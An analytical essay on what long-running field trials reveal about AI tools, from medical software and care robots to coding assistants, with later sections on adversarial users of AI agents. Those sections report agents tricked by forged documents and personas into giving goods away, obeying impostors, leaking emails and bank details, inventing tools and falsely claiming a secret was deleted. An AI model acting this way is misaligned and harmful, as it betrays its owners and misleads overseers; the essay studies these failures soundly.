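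A clinical officer named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped her catch a possible heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. Cases like this matter a great deal to the family but are too rare to change an average over 14 days.

The two studies also had different results for clinicians' time. In the first, the median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. If the mean difference were similar, Penda's 400,000 visits a year would take almost 23,000 more hours of clinicians' time. In the later trial, the median was 11 minutes in both groups. Faster software or more practice with it may have removed the delay, or the studies may have measured the length of visits differently.

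### Colonoscopy after months with AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the video as the doctor works. In a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials, these tools raised the rate by 8.1 percentage points.

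Those trials compared examinations with and without AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied whether regular use of AI changes how well doctors work when it is off. Four Polish centres introduced the AI in late 2021 as part of a larger trial. From then on, it came on automatically on some dates and stayed off on others, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it.

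The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived and the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre afterwards, to give doctors time to get used to the tool. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before the tool arrived and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

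The 19 doctors were specialists who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had an average of almost 28 years' experience. If relying on AI caused the fall, their experience didn't prevent it.

Reliance could do this in at least two ways. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) distinguish automation bias from skill reallocation in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the study with the same title. Automation bias occurs when a doctor accepts a wrong suggestion from a tool. Skill reallocation happens gradually, as a doctor practises a task less because a tool does it reliably. Only skill reallocation could directly explain worse results with the tool switched off. Another letter in the same issue cites eye-tracking research in which doctors moved their eyes less over the bowel wall when they had AI,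 as if they were waiting for the software to mark something.

### Other explanations for the fall

A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from anything else that changed that winter. For example, the patients examined afterwards were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. They could not fully adjust for the reason for the examination, because they did not know it for more than a third of patients.

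The doctors' workload is another possible cause. They performed 795 eligible examinations in the first period. In the second they performed 1,382 (648 without AI and 734 with it), even excluding the first 100 at each centre. Doctors with so many more patients to see might search less carefully without having lost any skill, and the published comparison does not separate the effect of workload from that of lost skill.

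The fall also seems to have mainly affected less serious growths. Doctors found about the same number of advanced adenomas per examination in both periods (0.062 and 0.063). They found cancer in six patients before and eight after. These numbers show no harmful change, but they are too small to rule one out.

Evidence from elsewhere suggests the opposite. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on research by Okumura and colleagues, calls their results on AI-assisted colonoscopy a reassuring signal. Replying to critics, Budzyń and colleagues described their study as a source of hypotheses and called for rigorous trials. One such trial could randomize doctors instead of dates, with some working with AI and others without it for several months, then all working without it.

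If the loss of skill is real, short trials may also exaggerate the benefit of AI. Suppose a doctor finds adenomas in 28% of patients before using the tool. After several months of use, the doctor finds them in 30% of patients when using AI and 22% when working without it. A trial at that point would report a gain of eight percentage points, although the detection rate with AI is only two points higher than it was before the tool arrived. Budzyń and colleagues raise the possibility that this loss of skill affected the control groups in earlier trials.

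Clinicians at Penda seemed to improve as they used the software. The share of visits in which its first check produced a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, while it stayed at 45–50% among the others. Those with the tool were apparently avoiding some mistakes before the software pointed them out. But they may partly have learned to write notes that didn't trigger alerts, much as Tesla drivers learned to avoid warnings from the steering-wheel sensor. Penda could test this by hiding the alerts from experienced users for a month and having physicians re-examine some of those users' patients.

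The timing of the AI's input may explain why clinicians seemed to learn from one tool and lose skill with the other. Penda clinicians write down a diagnosis before they see a criticism with reasons, while a colonoscopy tool marks suspected polyps as the doctor is still looking for them. No study has compared the two arrangements directly. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals measure performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular practice with it switched off.

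### Care robots and the work they create

Unlike many private homes, care homes have staff on site who can restart a robot. Robots for people with dementia at home missed many sessions because no caregiver was available. But care staff work in shifts, and any time they spend on a robot is taken from looking after residents.

The STRANDS project placed robots in a care hospital in Vienna and measured how long they could run without help. Running unaided for long periods is much harder than succeeding in a demonstration. For example, a robot that docked with its charger correctly 99% of the time, and needed to dock six times a day, would miss the charger about once every 17 days. Its chance of going 30 days without a miss would be 0.99¹⁸⁰, or about one in six, but an afternoon's test would probably show no failures.

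In *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues (2026) draw on STRANDS to conclude that simple robots that dock reliably and are easy for staff to adjust stay in use longer than robots that have many features and need frequent attention. They recommend recording the time between failures, the time each repair takes and the number of remote resets.

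The time a robot runs between failures can be misleading on its own because it leaves out repair time, which depends on who does the repairs. For example, a robot that stops every ten days until a nurse spends five minutes freeing it would be available over 99.9% of the time. One that runs for 30 days and then waits four days for an engineer would be available only 88% of the time, though it would take up less of the nurses' time. A care home needs to know both the running time and the availability.

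False alarms also add up across a building. If a fall detector raises one false alarm every five days for each of 40 residents, staff will answer eight a day. If each takes six minutes, they will spend 48 minutes a day walking to rooms where nobody has fallen. A one-day trial in one room would probably produce no false alarms. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues therefore suggest reporting false alarms per resident per day and changes in caregivers' workload, along with the usual accuracy measures.

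Staff time can determine whether a robot helps. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues describe a three-month trial in a British care home, where staff used the humanoid robot Pepper for about an hour a day, mostly with one resident at a time. The sessions went better when staff could easily adapt the activities, but unreliable equipment and time pressure got in the way. They also report that PARO, a robotic seal, can calm people with dementia and improve their mood when staff plan its sessions, and that it is less effective when left in a common room. If an hour with a robot takes an hour of a carer's time, a fair trial would compare it with an hour of the carer's company without the robot.

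Such comparisons are rare. Trials in homes have no standard way of reporting maintenance time or how often a robot needed remote support, so buyers can't easily tell which robot creates less work.

### Fourteen Mondays in a nursery

*Long-Term Integration of a Robot in an Inclusive Daycare* (Rixen, Gerling and Bruno, 2026) describes a field trial in a German nursery with about 45 disabled and non-disabled children aged one to six. Rixen worked there as a part-time caregiver one day a week for about a year. During the last four months, he brought NAO, a small humanoid robot, on 14 Mondays. The robot was absent for the rest of each week, so the trial was long but not live-in.

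The NAO robot recognised picture cards and spoke a matching phrase, such as "I want to go to the garden", to give children who could not speak a way to express their wishes. In the first two sessions, all but one of the children were strongly interested. The other child was frightened but approached the robot in the second session. Over the next ten or so sessions, the children used it less often but in more inventive ways. They made it a princess in a game about knights. One child, told that the gymnasium was closed to them that day, showed NAO the gymnasium card and argued that the robot wanted to go too.

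A single visit would have shown the enthusiasm but not the decline or the new games. It might also have made the robot seem to serve the children it was designed for better than it did. Card recognition generally worked, but younger children and some disabled children had trouble holding a card at an angle the camera could read. Many disabled children never used the robot to communicate as intended, though one practised repeating its words.

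The hardware also caused problems. NAO was too quiet for a noisy room, so Rixen turned up the volume. It fell over when a toddler hugged it and when excited children pushed it, so he eventually kept it seated. A laboratory could have tested for both problems in minutes by playing a recording of a noisy nursery and pushing the robot firmly.

The caregivers took longer to adapt. At first they sometimes carried the robot out of sight before lunch, because one child playing with it could unsettle a whole group that was supposed to sit still. By the last two sessions they left it in the room. They had it speak during the morning circle in one session and say the words before a meal in another. A shorter trial would have shown mainly the disruption, but one example of each new use is weak evidence of a lasting routine.

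The robot may have added to the caregivers' work, since they had to settle disputes over it and fit it around the day's activities. Staff turnover made this harder, because people who left took their knowledge of the robot with them. Rixen and colleagues did not measure how much time this work took. Rixen set up the robot and its laptop every Monday and dealt with malfunctions, so the caregivers never had to run it entirely on their own. Leaving the robot with them for a month without him would show how much work it creates and whether they still choose to switch it on.

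## AI assistants at work over months

Employers buy AI assistants mainly to save staff time. A timed laboratory task can measure how quickly someone finishes one piece of work with an assistant. Over months of ordinary work, people also choose which jobs to give it, correct its mistakes, pass its output to colleagues and find uses for any time they save.

### A slowdown that developers did not notice

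Early experiments with coding assistants found large gains. When Peng and colleagues asked developers to write a very basic web server, AI sped them up by 56%. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues object that most software work looks nothing like this task, and that language models had probably seen many similar programs in training.

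Becker and colleagues work at METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Between February and June 2025 they studied 16 developers working on large open-source projects, which averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The developers had worked on them for an average of five years. They listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

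Across the 246 tasks, the developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

The developers also reported their own working times, but they were recording time they had just spent, whereas judging AI's effect meant imagining the same task without it. They were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take longest, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times.

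Screen recordings show that the developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up when they used AI, and more of it prompting, waiting and reviewing. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Some said working with AI took less effort, which may be why it seemed faster.

Researchers could have found this slowdown in a short laboratory study by recruiting people who knew a large project thoroughly and giving them real work on it. The tasks in the trial averaged two hours, and Becker and colleagues found no clear learning effect over the first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor. They thought AI might still speed up new projects or work on unfamiliar code.

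### Developers who would not work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, using newer tools, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include the possibility of no change.

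METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take the developer 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI.

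Withholding tasks from a trial can hide most of AI's benefit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take four hours without AI. AI saves 10% of the time on six of them and half the time on the other four. Using it for everything would cut her work from 40 hours to 29.6, or by 26%. If she withholds the four tasks that gain most, even a perfectly run trial will show only a 10% saving, because it randomly assigns only the tasks she submits.

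If developers drop tasks after the coin flip, the two groups of tasks are no longer comparable. Suppose each group contains two tasks that take two hours and two that take ten, with or without AI. If a developer abandons the long tasks whenever she can't use AI, the average time will be two hours without AI and six hours with it, so AI would appear to triple the time. In METR's trial, some developers were less likely to finish tasks when AI was not allowed, and one finished none of those tasks.

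METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound. This is plausible, but it assumes that developers know which tasks AI speeds up, and in the first trial they were wrong about its overall effect. The estimates could also be too high. If developers have lost practice at working without AI, as the Polish endoscopists may have, the comparison will exaggerate how much better they perform with AI than they did before they used it.

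A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), starts from an overall speed-up of 6%. The estimate rises to about 20% under assumptions chosen to favour large gains among the missing tasks and developers.

People's own estimates are much higher. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked about the value of their work, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how the question was worded. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for things they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher might build an interactive chart in an hour instead of three days, but the chart may add little to the project.

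METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between believed and measured effects, reported the smallest gains in value. Seven respondents reported at least a tenfold change on two or more of the value questions. METR could check public work by two of them and was confident both had overstated the change. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, so enthusiasts may also be overrepresented.

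### Copilot in the British civil service

Governments have relied heavily on such estimates. In the last three months of 2024, 20,000 British civil servants tried Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into programs such as Word and Outlook (Government Digital Service, *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment*, 2025). They reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day (IDM, *UK Government Trial finds Copilot is a timesaver*). A six-month trial with 3,549 staff at the Department for Work and Pensions estimated the saving at 19 minutes a day (Markson, *Copilot trial*, 2026). That trial also used self-reports, did not allocate licences at random and took no measurements beforehand (Technology Record, *UK government trial finds Microsoft 365 Copilot boosts job satisfaction*).

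The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) compared such reports with observed work. The department issued 1,000 licences for three months and analysed 300 users' diaries, most of which covered one week in November. It then watched six Copilot users and five non-users do set tasks in sessions of up to an hour. An analyst scored the results without knowing who had used Copilot. The diaries and sessions did not cover identical tasks, so the table pairs the closest categories.

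| Task | Saving reported in diaries | Saving after adjustments | Observed time, with and without Copilot | Accuracy out of 5, with and without Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 2.0 hours | 0.6 hours | 25.0 and 20.6 minutes | 1.5 and 2.7 |
| Presentations | 0.8 hours | 0 hours | 10.8 and 18.5 minutes | 1.5 and 5 |
| Summarising | 1.6 hours | 0.8 hours | 12.6 and 41.6 minutes | 4 and 2.5 |
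| Emails | 0.2 hours | 0.2 hours | 7.5 and 7.7 minutes | 4.3 and 4 |

Copilot users summarised reports much faster and more accurately, which matches the diaries. But they were slower and less accurate at data analysis, where the diaries had shown one of the largest time savings. They finished presentations sooner, but their slides scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy and may take longer to correct than to make. With only 11 people, one skilled spreadsheet user could have changed the data analysis result.

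For emails, the short evaluation corrected a weakness of the field trial. The field trial's saving of 0.2 hours per email is 12 minutes, while the observed saving was 13 seconds, though the department describes the two as similarly small. Over ten emails a day, the first would save two hours and the second about two minutes. Real emails may be harder than the test ones, but the test emails took less than eight minutes to write even without Copilot.

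The diaries also recorded what happened to the output, which a timed session cannot show. If staff had not used Copilot's output, or had done the task only because they had Copilot, the department replaced the reported saving with a loss equal to the time spent. If an official spent an hour with Copilot on an analysis that would have taken five hours without it, and that nobody would otherwise have done, this adjustment would change a four-hour saving to a one-hour loss. The true benefit depends on whether the analysis was worth an hour of the official's time.

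The department found no robust evidence that the time savings had made staff more productive, though it had collected little data on this. Some staff used the time for policy work, and others for training or a lunchtime walk. A walk may well be good for staff, but it would not be counted as output.

### How a saving becomes extra hours

An AI assistant can save time on the average document and still lengthen the working week. Suppose an official writes ten briefings a week at two hours each. With the assistant, each one takes 1.2 hours to draft and 15 minutes to check, and two of the ten need another hour of rework. Because briefings are now easier to produce, her manager starts asking for 14 a week. If the same share need rework, she now spends about 23 hours a week on briefings, up from 20.

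| Work included | Hours a week |
|---|---|
| Ten briefings without the assistant | 20.0 |
| Ten with the assistant, drafting only | 12.0 |
| Ten, with checking | 14.5 |
| Ten, with checking and rework | 16.5 |
| Fourteen, with checking and rework | 23.1 |

A laboratory test of drafting would show a 40% time saving. Checking and rework reduce this to 17.5%, and with four extra briefings she works about three hours longer than before. If the extra briefings are useful, she produces 40% more in 15.5% more time. The saving can also grow. If after three months she knows which mistakes to look for, checks each draft in six minutes and reworks only one of the ten, the original ten briefings will take 14 hours.

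The effect on a whole job also depends on how much of it the assistant speeds up. In a July note, METR (2026) models a researcher who divides a fixed amount of time between coding and other work. In the model, AI multiplies total output by [βg^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1)), where β is the share of time spent coding before AI, g is the speed-up in coding and σ measures how easily coding can replace other work. With β = 0.4 and g = 3, output rises by a factor of only 1.36 if every piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work (σ = 0), and by a factor of 1.8 if the researcher can easily shift towards coding (σ = 2).

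Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, saw such shifts at a US technology company with about 200 employees. From April to December 2025, they observed work in the office two days a week, followed internal communication channels and held more than 40 in-depth interviews, they write in *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, reprinted by the American Association for Physician Leadership. The company offered all employees AI subscriptions but did not require their use, according to ITPro.

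Counts writes in the university's account that employees worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and worked during more hours of the day, often without being asked. Product managers and designers began writing code, according to The Star's *AI promised to save time. Researchers find it’s doing the opposite* (2026). TechSpective (2026) reports that engineers then had to coach these colleagues and review their half-finished code. A survey of only the product managers would have recorded a time saving and missed the engineers' extra work.

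People also ran several AI agents at once and revived tasks they had long put off, according to a passage quoted in Willison (2026). Ranganathan and Ye warn that the larger workload can lead to fatigue, burnout and worse decisions as the pleasure of experimenting fades, so a one-week trial would mainly have recorded the enthusiasm.

The study covered one company and had no comparison group, so it can't show how much AI contributed to the longer workday. A big product launch that autumn, for example, could also have lengthened it. But because the researchers were regularly present, they could see how work moved between people, which a timed task for one person could not have shown.

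### More code and more projects

Records from many companies suggest that the engineers' reviewing burden was not unusual. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) analysed activity at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. They compared changes at firms that had adopted AI coding tools with changes at firms that adopted them later or not at all. After firms introduced coding agents, lines of code rose by 30% and pull requests (sets of changes submitted for review) rose by 23%.

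Chen and Stratton found no significant increase in the number of tasks that teams completed and put into use, and their estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. Reviews took longer, and a larger share of the changes needed revision. They found no sign that completed tasks had become bigger, a change that could have hidden a real gain. The comparison assumes that early and late adopters would have developed in similar ways without the AI assistants.

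A randomised trial found a similar gap between starting and finishing projects. In March 2026, Anthropic gave 400 social scientists who had not yet adopted coding agents two months of free access to its agent, Claude Code. Over the next six months, they started 14% more empirical studies than a control group but did not submit or post more papers than that group, according to Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026). Six months is short for a social science paper, so some of the extra studies may still produce one.

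The control group could also use AI, which avoided the problem of people refusing to work without it. But this weakened the contrast between the groups, since 42% of the researchers with free access used AI for data analysis, compared with 35% of the control group. The trial therefore measured the effect of being given Claude Code rather than of using AI at all. Researchers who had adopted agents on their own produced more research than those who hadn't, but they may have been more productive to begin with.

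### An old figure describes an old tool

The 19% slowdown was measured with the tools of early 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is now many versions out of date, and by February 2026 METR's researchers thought developers were probably gaining more from AI than a year earlier. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research and development were also becoming harder to measure. Epoch AI, a research group, tested models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In an earlier attempt, models had failed every task, but by October Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra averaged 65% on the group's scoring guide (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

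METR's latest design no longer asks anyone to work without AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of working time to make a program for training an AI model run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because everyone does the same task, participants can't hold back the tasks that AI would speed up most. But the pilot compares two models, so it doesn't show how much time either one saves compared with working without AI, and a fixed task excludes extra projects and a colleague's review.

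In ordinary work, a better model may make less difference. A US export-control order made Fable 5 unavailable for about two and a half weeks in June 2026, and developers who had been using it mostly went back to Claude Opus 4.8. They still got almost as many code changes accepted, according to Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), which summarises a paper by Yining Hua of Harvard. Opus 4.8 was newer than the model in METR's pilot, and changes already awaiting review could have kept the numbers up for some of that time. If review speed is the limit, though, developers could write code almost twice as fast without getting much more of it accepted.

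## How playful and hostile participants change the findings

In METR's second trial, developers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, which affected the result even though they weren't trying to make AI look good or bad. Adversarial participants deliberately try to make the system fail, for fun, for gain or because a researcher asked. They find weaknesses that ordinary users might never reach, but they also raise the failure rate above what most owners of the system would see. Polite participants can lower it by correcting the system's mistakes or rating it generously.

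### Several tricks a day at every vending machine

Andon Labs' seven office vending machines had more than 500 users by August 2025. According to the company's *Safety Report* (2025), customers at every site usually tried several times a day to fool the agent or get it to misbehave. The company treats these attempts as free safety testing but admits that they may make the trial less realistic. It may move to less hostile settings if models improve and become aware of their unusual situation. Frequent strange requests from customers give an agent good reason to treat the shop as a test.

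In one case, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 held a "happy hour" and sold everything for $1. When a customer found nothing to buy, the agent offered $50 of credit for $1. Another customer, whom Andon Labs calls Ben, asked for a thousand of these. The agent first offered him $1,000 of credit for $1,000, which would have cost the shop nothing. When Ben told it to do the maths correctly, it raised the credit to $50,000 and let him pay the $1,000 out of that credit.

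Andon Labs counts this as a direct loss of $49,000, but it was a debt on paper. All seven machines together had sold only about $14,000 of goods, and the agent later cancelled orders from the happy hour. The agent estimated that filling those orders would have cost about $493,000 and brought in $40. That estimate presumably includes joke orders, such as a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. The happy hour was already selling goods below cost, so Ben had not caused the original mistake. Honest customers would also have lost the shop money, but probably a few dollars at a time.

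An earlier customer had asked the agent to include scores for trust and business in every message, which may have made things worse. The agent gave Ben 10 out of 10 for both as he ran up the credit. Andon Labs thought the agent gave far more weight to these scores than to profit. One person's joke can therefore change how an agent treats later customers.

The researchers' own questions can also produce failures. Andon Labs describes agents inventing a purchasing tool, a pricing team and a safety inspection document, each in reply to a question from one of its own staff. Two of the questions assumed that something existed when it didn't, and few customers would ask for last month's safety inspection. These cases show that the agents would invent facts when questioned, but not that ordinary customers often received invented answers.

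### When the customers get bored

The number of attacks can also change during a trial. According to Anthropic, staff at its office tired of pressing for discounts and largely moved on to other tricks, such as trying to buy gold bars below the market price. They also persuaded Claudius, the shopkeeping agent, to end every message with a particular emoji. After many months these attempts became less frequent too, much as families lost interest in their home robots.

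A drop in unreasonable requests could account for part of the shop's better results in its second phase. Suppose an agent grants 60% of unreasonable requests for a discount. If customers make 100 such requests in the first month and 30 in the sixth, the number of bad discounts falls from 60 to 18, even though the agent is as easy to persuade as before. Anthropic could separate the effect of fewer requests from that of a more resistant agent by publishing the number of requests along with the number of discounts.

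Claudius had also become better at honest business, so staff boredom can't explain all of its improvement. But it was still vulnerable to staff who tried to trick it, and fewer of them were trying, so Anthropic needed new people to restore the pressure.

### Seventy journalists

In late 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put a machine in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom for three weeks. Joanna Stern, a columnist there, stocked it by hand and described the results in an article carried by To Vima.

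The first version used Claude Sonnet 3.7, like the original shop. It followed its rules strictly while only a handful of colleagues could message it. Stern then opened the channel to nearly 70 journalists. One of them spent more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and Claudius announced a day of free goods. Another cited a made-up company rule, and Claudius set every price to zero. It also approved a PlayStation 5, a live fish and some wine, and gave them all away. It was soon more than $1,000 in the red.

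After a week, Anthropic replaced this version with one based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and supervised by the manager agent, Seymour Cash. The new version refused price cuts and special orders for a while, until the journalist who had sent the 140 messages came back with forged company documents. Both agents accepted that a board had suspended the manager's powers and stopped all sales for profit, so everything became free again.

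Claudius would have done well in a test with only the first handful of colleagues. A larger group is more likely to break a system, even if its members are no more skilled. If each attempt to break the system has a 2% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 10% when five people try once each and about 76% when 70 people do. The odds are probably worse for the agent in a shared channel, because people can copy and improve each other's tricks.

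Other things changed along with the size of the crowd. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius may have lost track of its instructions as messages filled its context window. Testing a newly started agent with 70 people would help to show whether the number of people or the message history mattered more. The comparison between the two versions was also unfair to the second, because by then the journalists had had a week of practice. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team behind the project, said the model had fewer safeguards than the Claude that customers use.

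Journalists also have a reason to make an agent fail, because a vending machine that orders a fish makes a better story than one that sells crisps at a small profit. They had little to gain beyond that story and some free snacks, whereas a thief who could resell the goods might have tried harder and kept quiet about it.

### Agents of Chaos

The most extensive field trial with adversarial participants took place in February 2026. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira and colleagues (2026) gave six agents email accounts, file storage, access to a shared chat server and freedom to run commands on their own computers. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. All six used OpenClaw, an open-source framework that lets a model keep its own notes and act without approval for each step. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers made ordinary requests of the agents or tried to make them fail.

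The researchers present eleven main cases, ten of which are failures. In several, an agent obeyed someone with no authority over it. Ash, the agent they tested most, gave a stranger a list of 124 emails. Another agent, Jarvis, disclosed bank details that the researchers had planted in its owner's mailbox. Ash also accepted an impostor as its owner and deleted its own files. Later, an impostor got it to email a false accusation to all its contacts. In another case, Ash followed harmful rules that a researcher had added to a document it trusted.

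Other failures involved poor judgement or wasted resources. After promising to keep a stranger's secret, Ash disabled its email program and said the secret was gone, though the message was still in the mailbox. Two agents kept ever-growing records for a stranger, whose large attachments eventually stopped their owner's mail server from working. Agents also started background tasks that had no set end. In the one failure that required no manipulation, the service behind an agent cut off its answers on politically sensitive topics with an unexplained error.

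Ash's response to a real grievance shows most clearly what accumulated history can add. Ash had published the names of six researchers without asking them. One complained and rejected each remedy as inadequate, and Ash made larger and larger concessions until it agreed to leave the server. It said more than a dozen times that it had finished responding, but kept replying. The complaint was persuasive because Ash had done something wrong earlier. Most of the other failures needed only a conversation, so researchers could have produced them in a laboratory in an afternoon if they had thought of the right request.

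In the eleventh case, one agent successfully taught another to download research papers. In five more cases, agents at least partly resisted the researchers. They rejected more than 14 attempts to pass off hidden or fake commands as genuine, and they refused to forge an email or alter stored records. In one case, an agent warned another about a suspicious request, but the other had already complied.

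The agents were good at refusing requests that looked like attacks but much worse at handling requests that looked like normal work, so a benchmark of familiar attacks would have made them look more resistant than they were. Some of this resistance was also weaker than it looked. When someone claimed that an impostor had stolen their owner's chat account, two agents rejected the claim after asking that same account to confirm its identity, a check that a real thief could have passed.

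### Why ten failures don't give a rate

One example proves that a failure can happen, but estimating how often it happens requires knowing the number of attempts. The researchers did not record every failed attempt. Several of them failed to impersonate Ash's owner before one succeeded. A success on the second attempt and a success on the two-hundredth would each appear as one case, but the risk to the agent's owner would be very different.

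The 16 cases aren't a random sample of requests. The researchers looked for weaknesses and followed up the promising ones, so ten failures and five cases of resistance don't mean that the agents fail two-thirds of the time. We also can't use the cases to rank the agents. Ash appears in eight of them and Flux, which had the same owner and model, in only one, largely because people spent more time on Ash. The timeline on the Shapira and colleagues website also lists an upgrade on 8 February, so early and late attempts may have tested slightly different systems.

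People can cause behaviour that seems to come from the agents alone. During the trial, the owner of two agents panicked and shut one down because the pair appeared to be stuck in an endless exchange, but a person had been stepping in every few messages to keep them going. The researchers then set up a real loop. Their accounts of how long it lasted range from about an hour to at least nine days, and anyone with a complete log should be able to work out the actual duration.

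The same confusion occurred on a much larger scale on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Agents there appeared to found a religion and declare hostility to humanity, and their posts made news around the world. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) used the timing of posts to estimate how many agents were acting on their own. An agent left alone typically wakes on a fixed schedule, such as every four hours, while a person can prompt it at any moment. Li counted an agent as autonomous if the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts was less than half the average gap, and took a standard deviation larger than the average gap as a sign of human influence.

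Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% posted regularly enough to be classed as autonomous, and 54.8% posted irregularly enough to suggest human influence. None of the six viral phenomena that Li traced began with a clearly autonomous agent. But timing is indirect evidence, because an unreliable server can also make posts irregular. Li's measures of content, such as promotional language, did not match the timing groups. The main check was a 44-hour shutdown, after which agents with irregular timing returned first. Owners had to log their agents back in by hand, so this may show only that those agents had more attentive owners. Most of this inference would have been unnecessary if the platform had recorded whether a person or a schedule triggered each post.

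### Help from friendly participants

Friendly participants can hide an agent's failures by stepping in before the failures cause damage. Andon Labs found that reminding an agent of its profit goal helped keep it on track, and some of these reminders came from customers. During the happy hour, one customer warned the agent about its finances. At Anthropic, an employee stopped an illegal contract for onions. Sales records would show the better results but not this help, which strangers might not have given.

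People may also give kind answers in questionnaires. In the pilot of its risk-assessment programme, NIST had both testers and trained annotators assess the same kinds of sessions, and turned their answers into risk scores from 0 to 10. The testers' scores were lower than the annotators' in five of six comparisons. For a meal-planning application in ordinary use, for example, the testers' score was 2.03 and the annotators' was 3.56. The gap may reflect politeness, but the two groups answered different questions, and a tester may not notice that a recipe contains the wrong ingredient.

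Being watched can have a similar effect. A driver who knows a camera is recording may keep her hands on the wheel longer. Long trials help somewhat, because people tend to relax about being recorded as the weeks pass, as the PlaceLab volunteer did. But a driver who has relaxed about the camera looks the same in the data as one who has grown careless. If drivers look away more in week 4 than in week 1, it may be partly because they have stopped performing for the camera.

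### Correcting for the share of attackers

If researchers know which requests were hostile, they can estimate how the system would do with fewer attacks. Suppose an office agent receives 200 requests in a trial, and 20 are attacks. If it gives in to 50% of the attacks and wrongly grants 2% of the ordinary requests, the expected number of failures is 10 + 3.6 = 13.6, or 6.8% of all requests.

Another company might want to use the same agent and expect 1% of requests to be attacks. If a is the share of attacks, the overall failure rate is a × 50% + (1 − a) × 2%. With a = 1%, this is 0.5% + 1.98%, or about 2.5%. The trial's headline figure would overstate the company's failure rate almost threefold.

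In August 2022 Meta released the chatbot BlenderBot 3 on a public website for adults in the United States. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, analysed about 228,000 conversations from the first three and a half months. They classed a conversation as adversarial if safety software had flagged more than 5% of its messages, and about a quarter of conversations were. Human raters judged a sample of the chatbot's replies and found 0.59% inappropriate in standard conversations, 2.4% in adversarial ones and 1.1% overall. If only 1% of the replies had come from adversarial conversations, the overall rate would have been about 0.61%.

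Xu and colleagues call their dividing line between adversarial and standard conversations relatively arbitrary. It may also be partly circular. If the flagged messages included the chatbot's own, an inappropriate reply could help put a conversation in the adversarial group, and the results would then understate how often the chatbot replied inappropriately in standard conversations.

Even with perfect labels, the accuracy of the corrected figure depends on the accuracy of the two rates used to calculate it. In the invented trial, four failures in 180 ordinary requests would be compatible with a true rate from about 0.6% to 5.6%. For a company with few attackers, this uncertainty about ordinary requests matters more than the uncertainty about attacks. A trial full of pranks may therefore poorly measure the failures that most of its customers will experience.

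A low overall failure rate can also hide large losses. Suppose a successful attack costs $1,000 and an ordinary mistake costs $2. If 1% of 10,000 requests were attacks, the agent would give in to 50 of the 100 attacks and make 198 ordinary mistakes. The attacks would account for about a fifth of the failures but $50,000 of the $50,396 lost.

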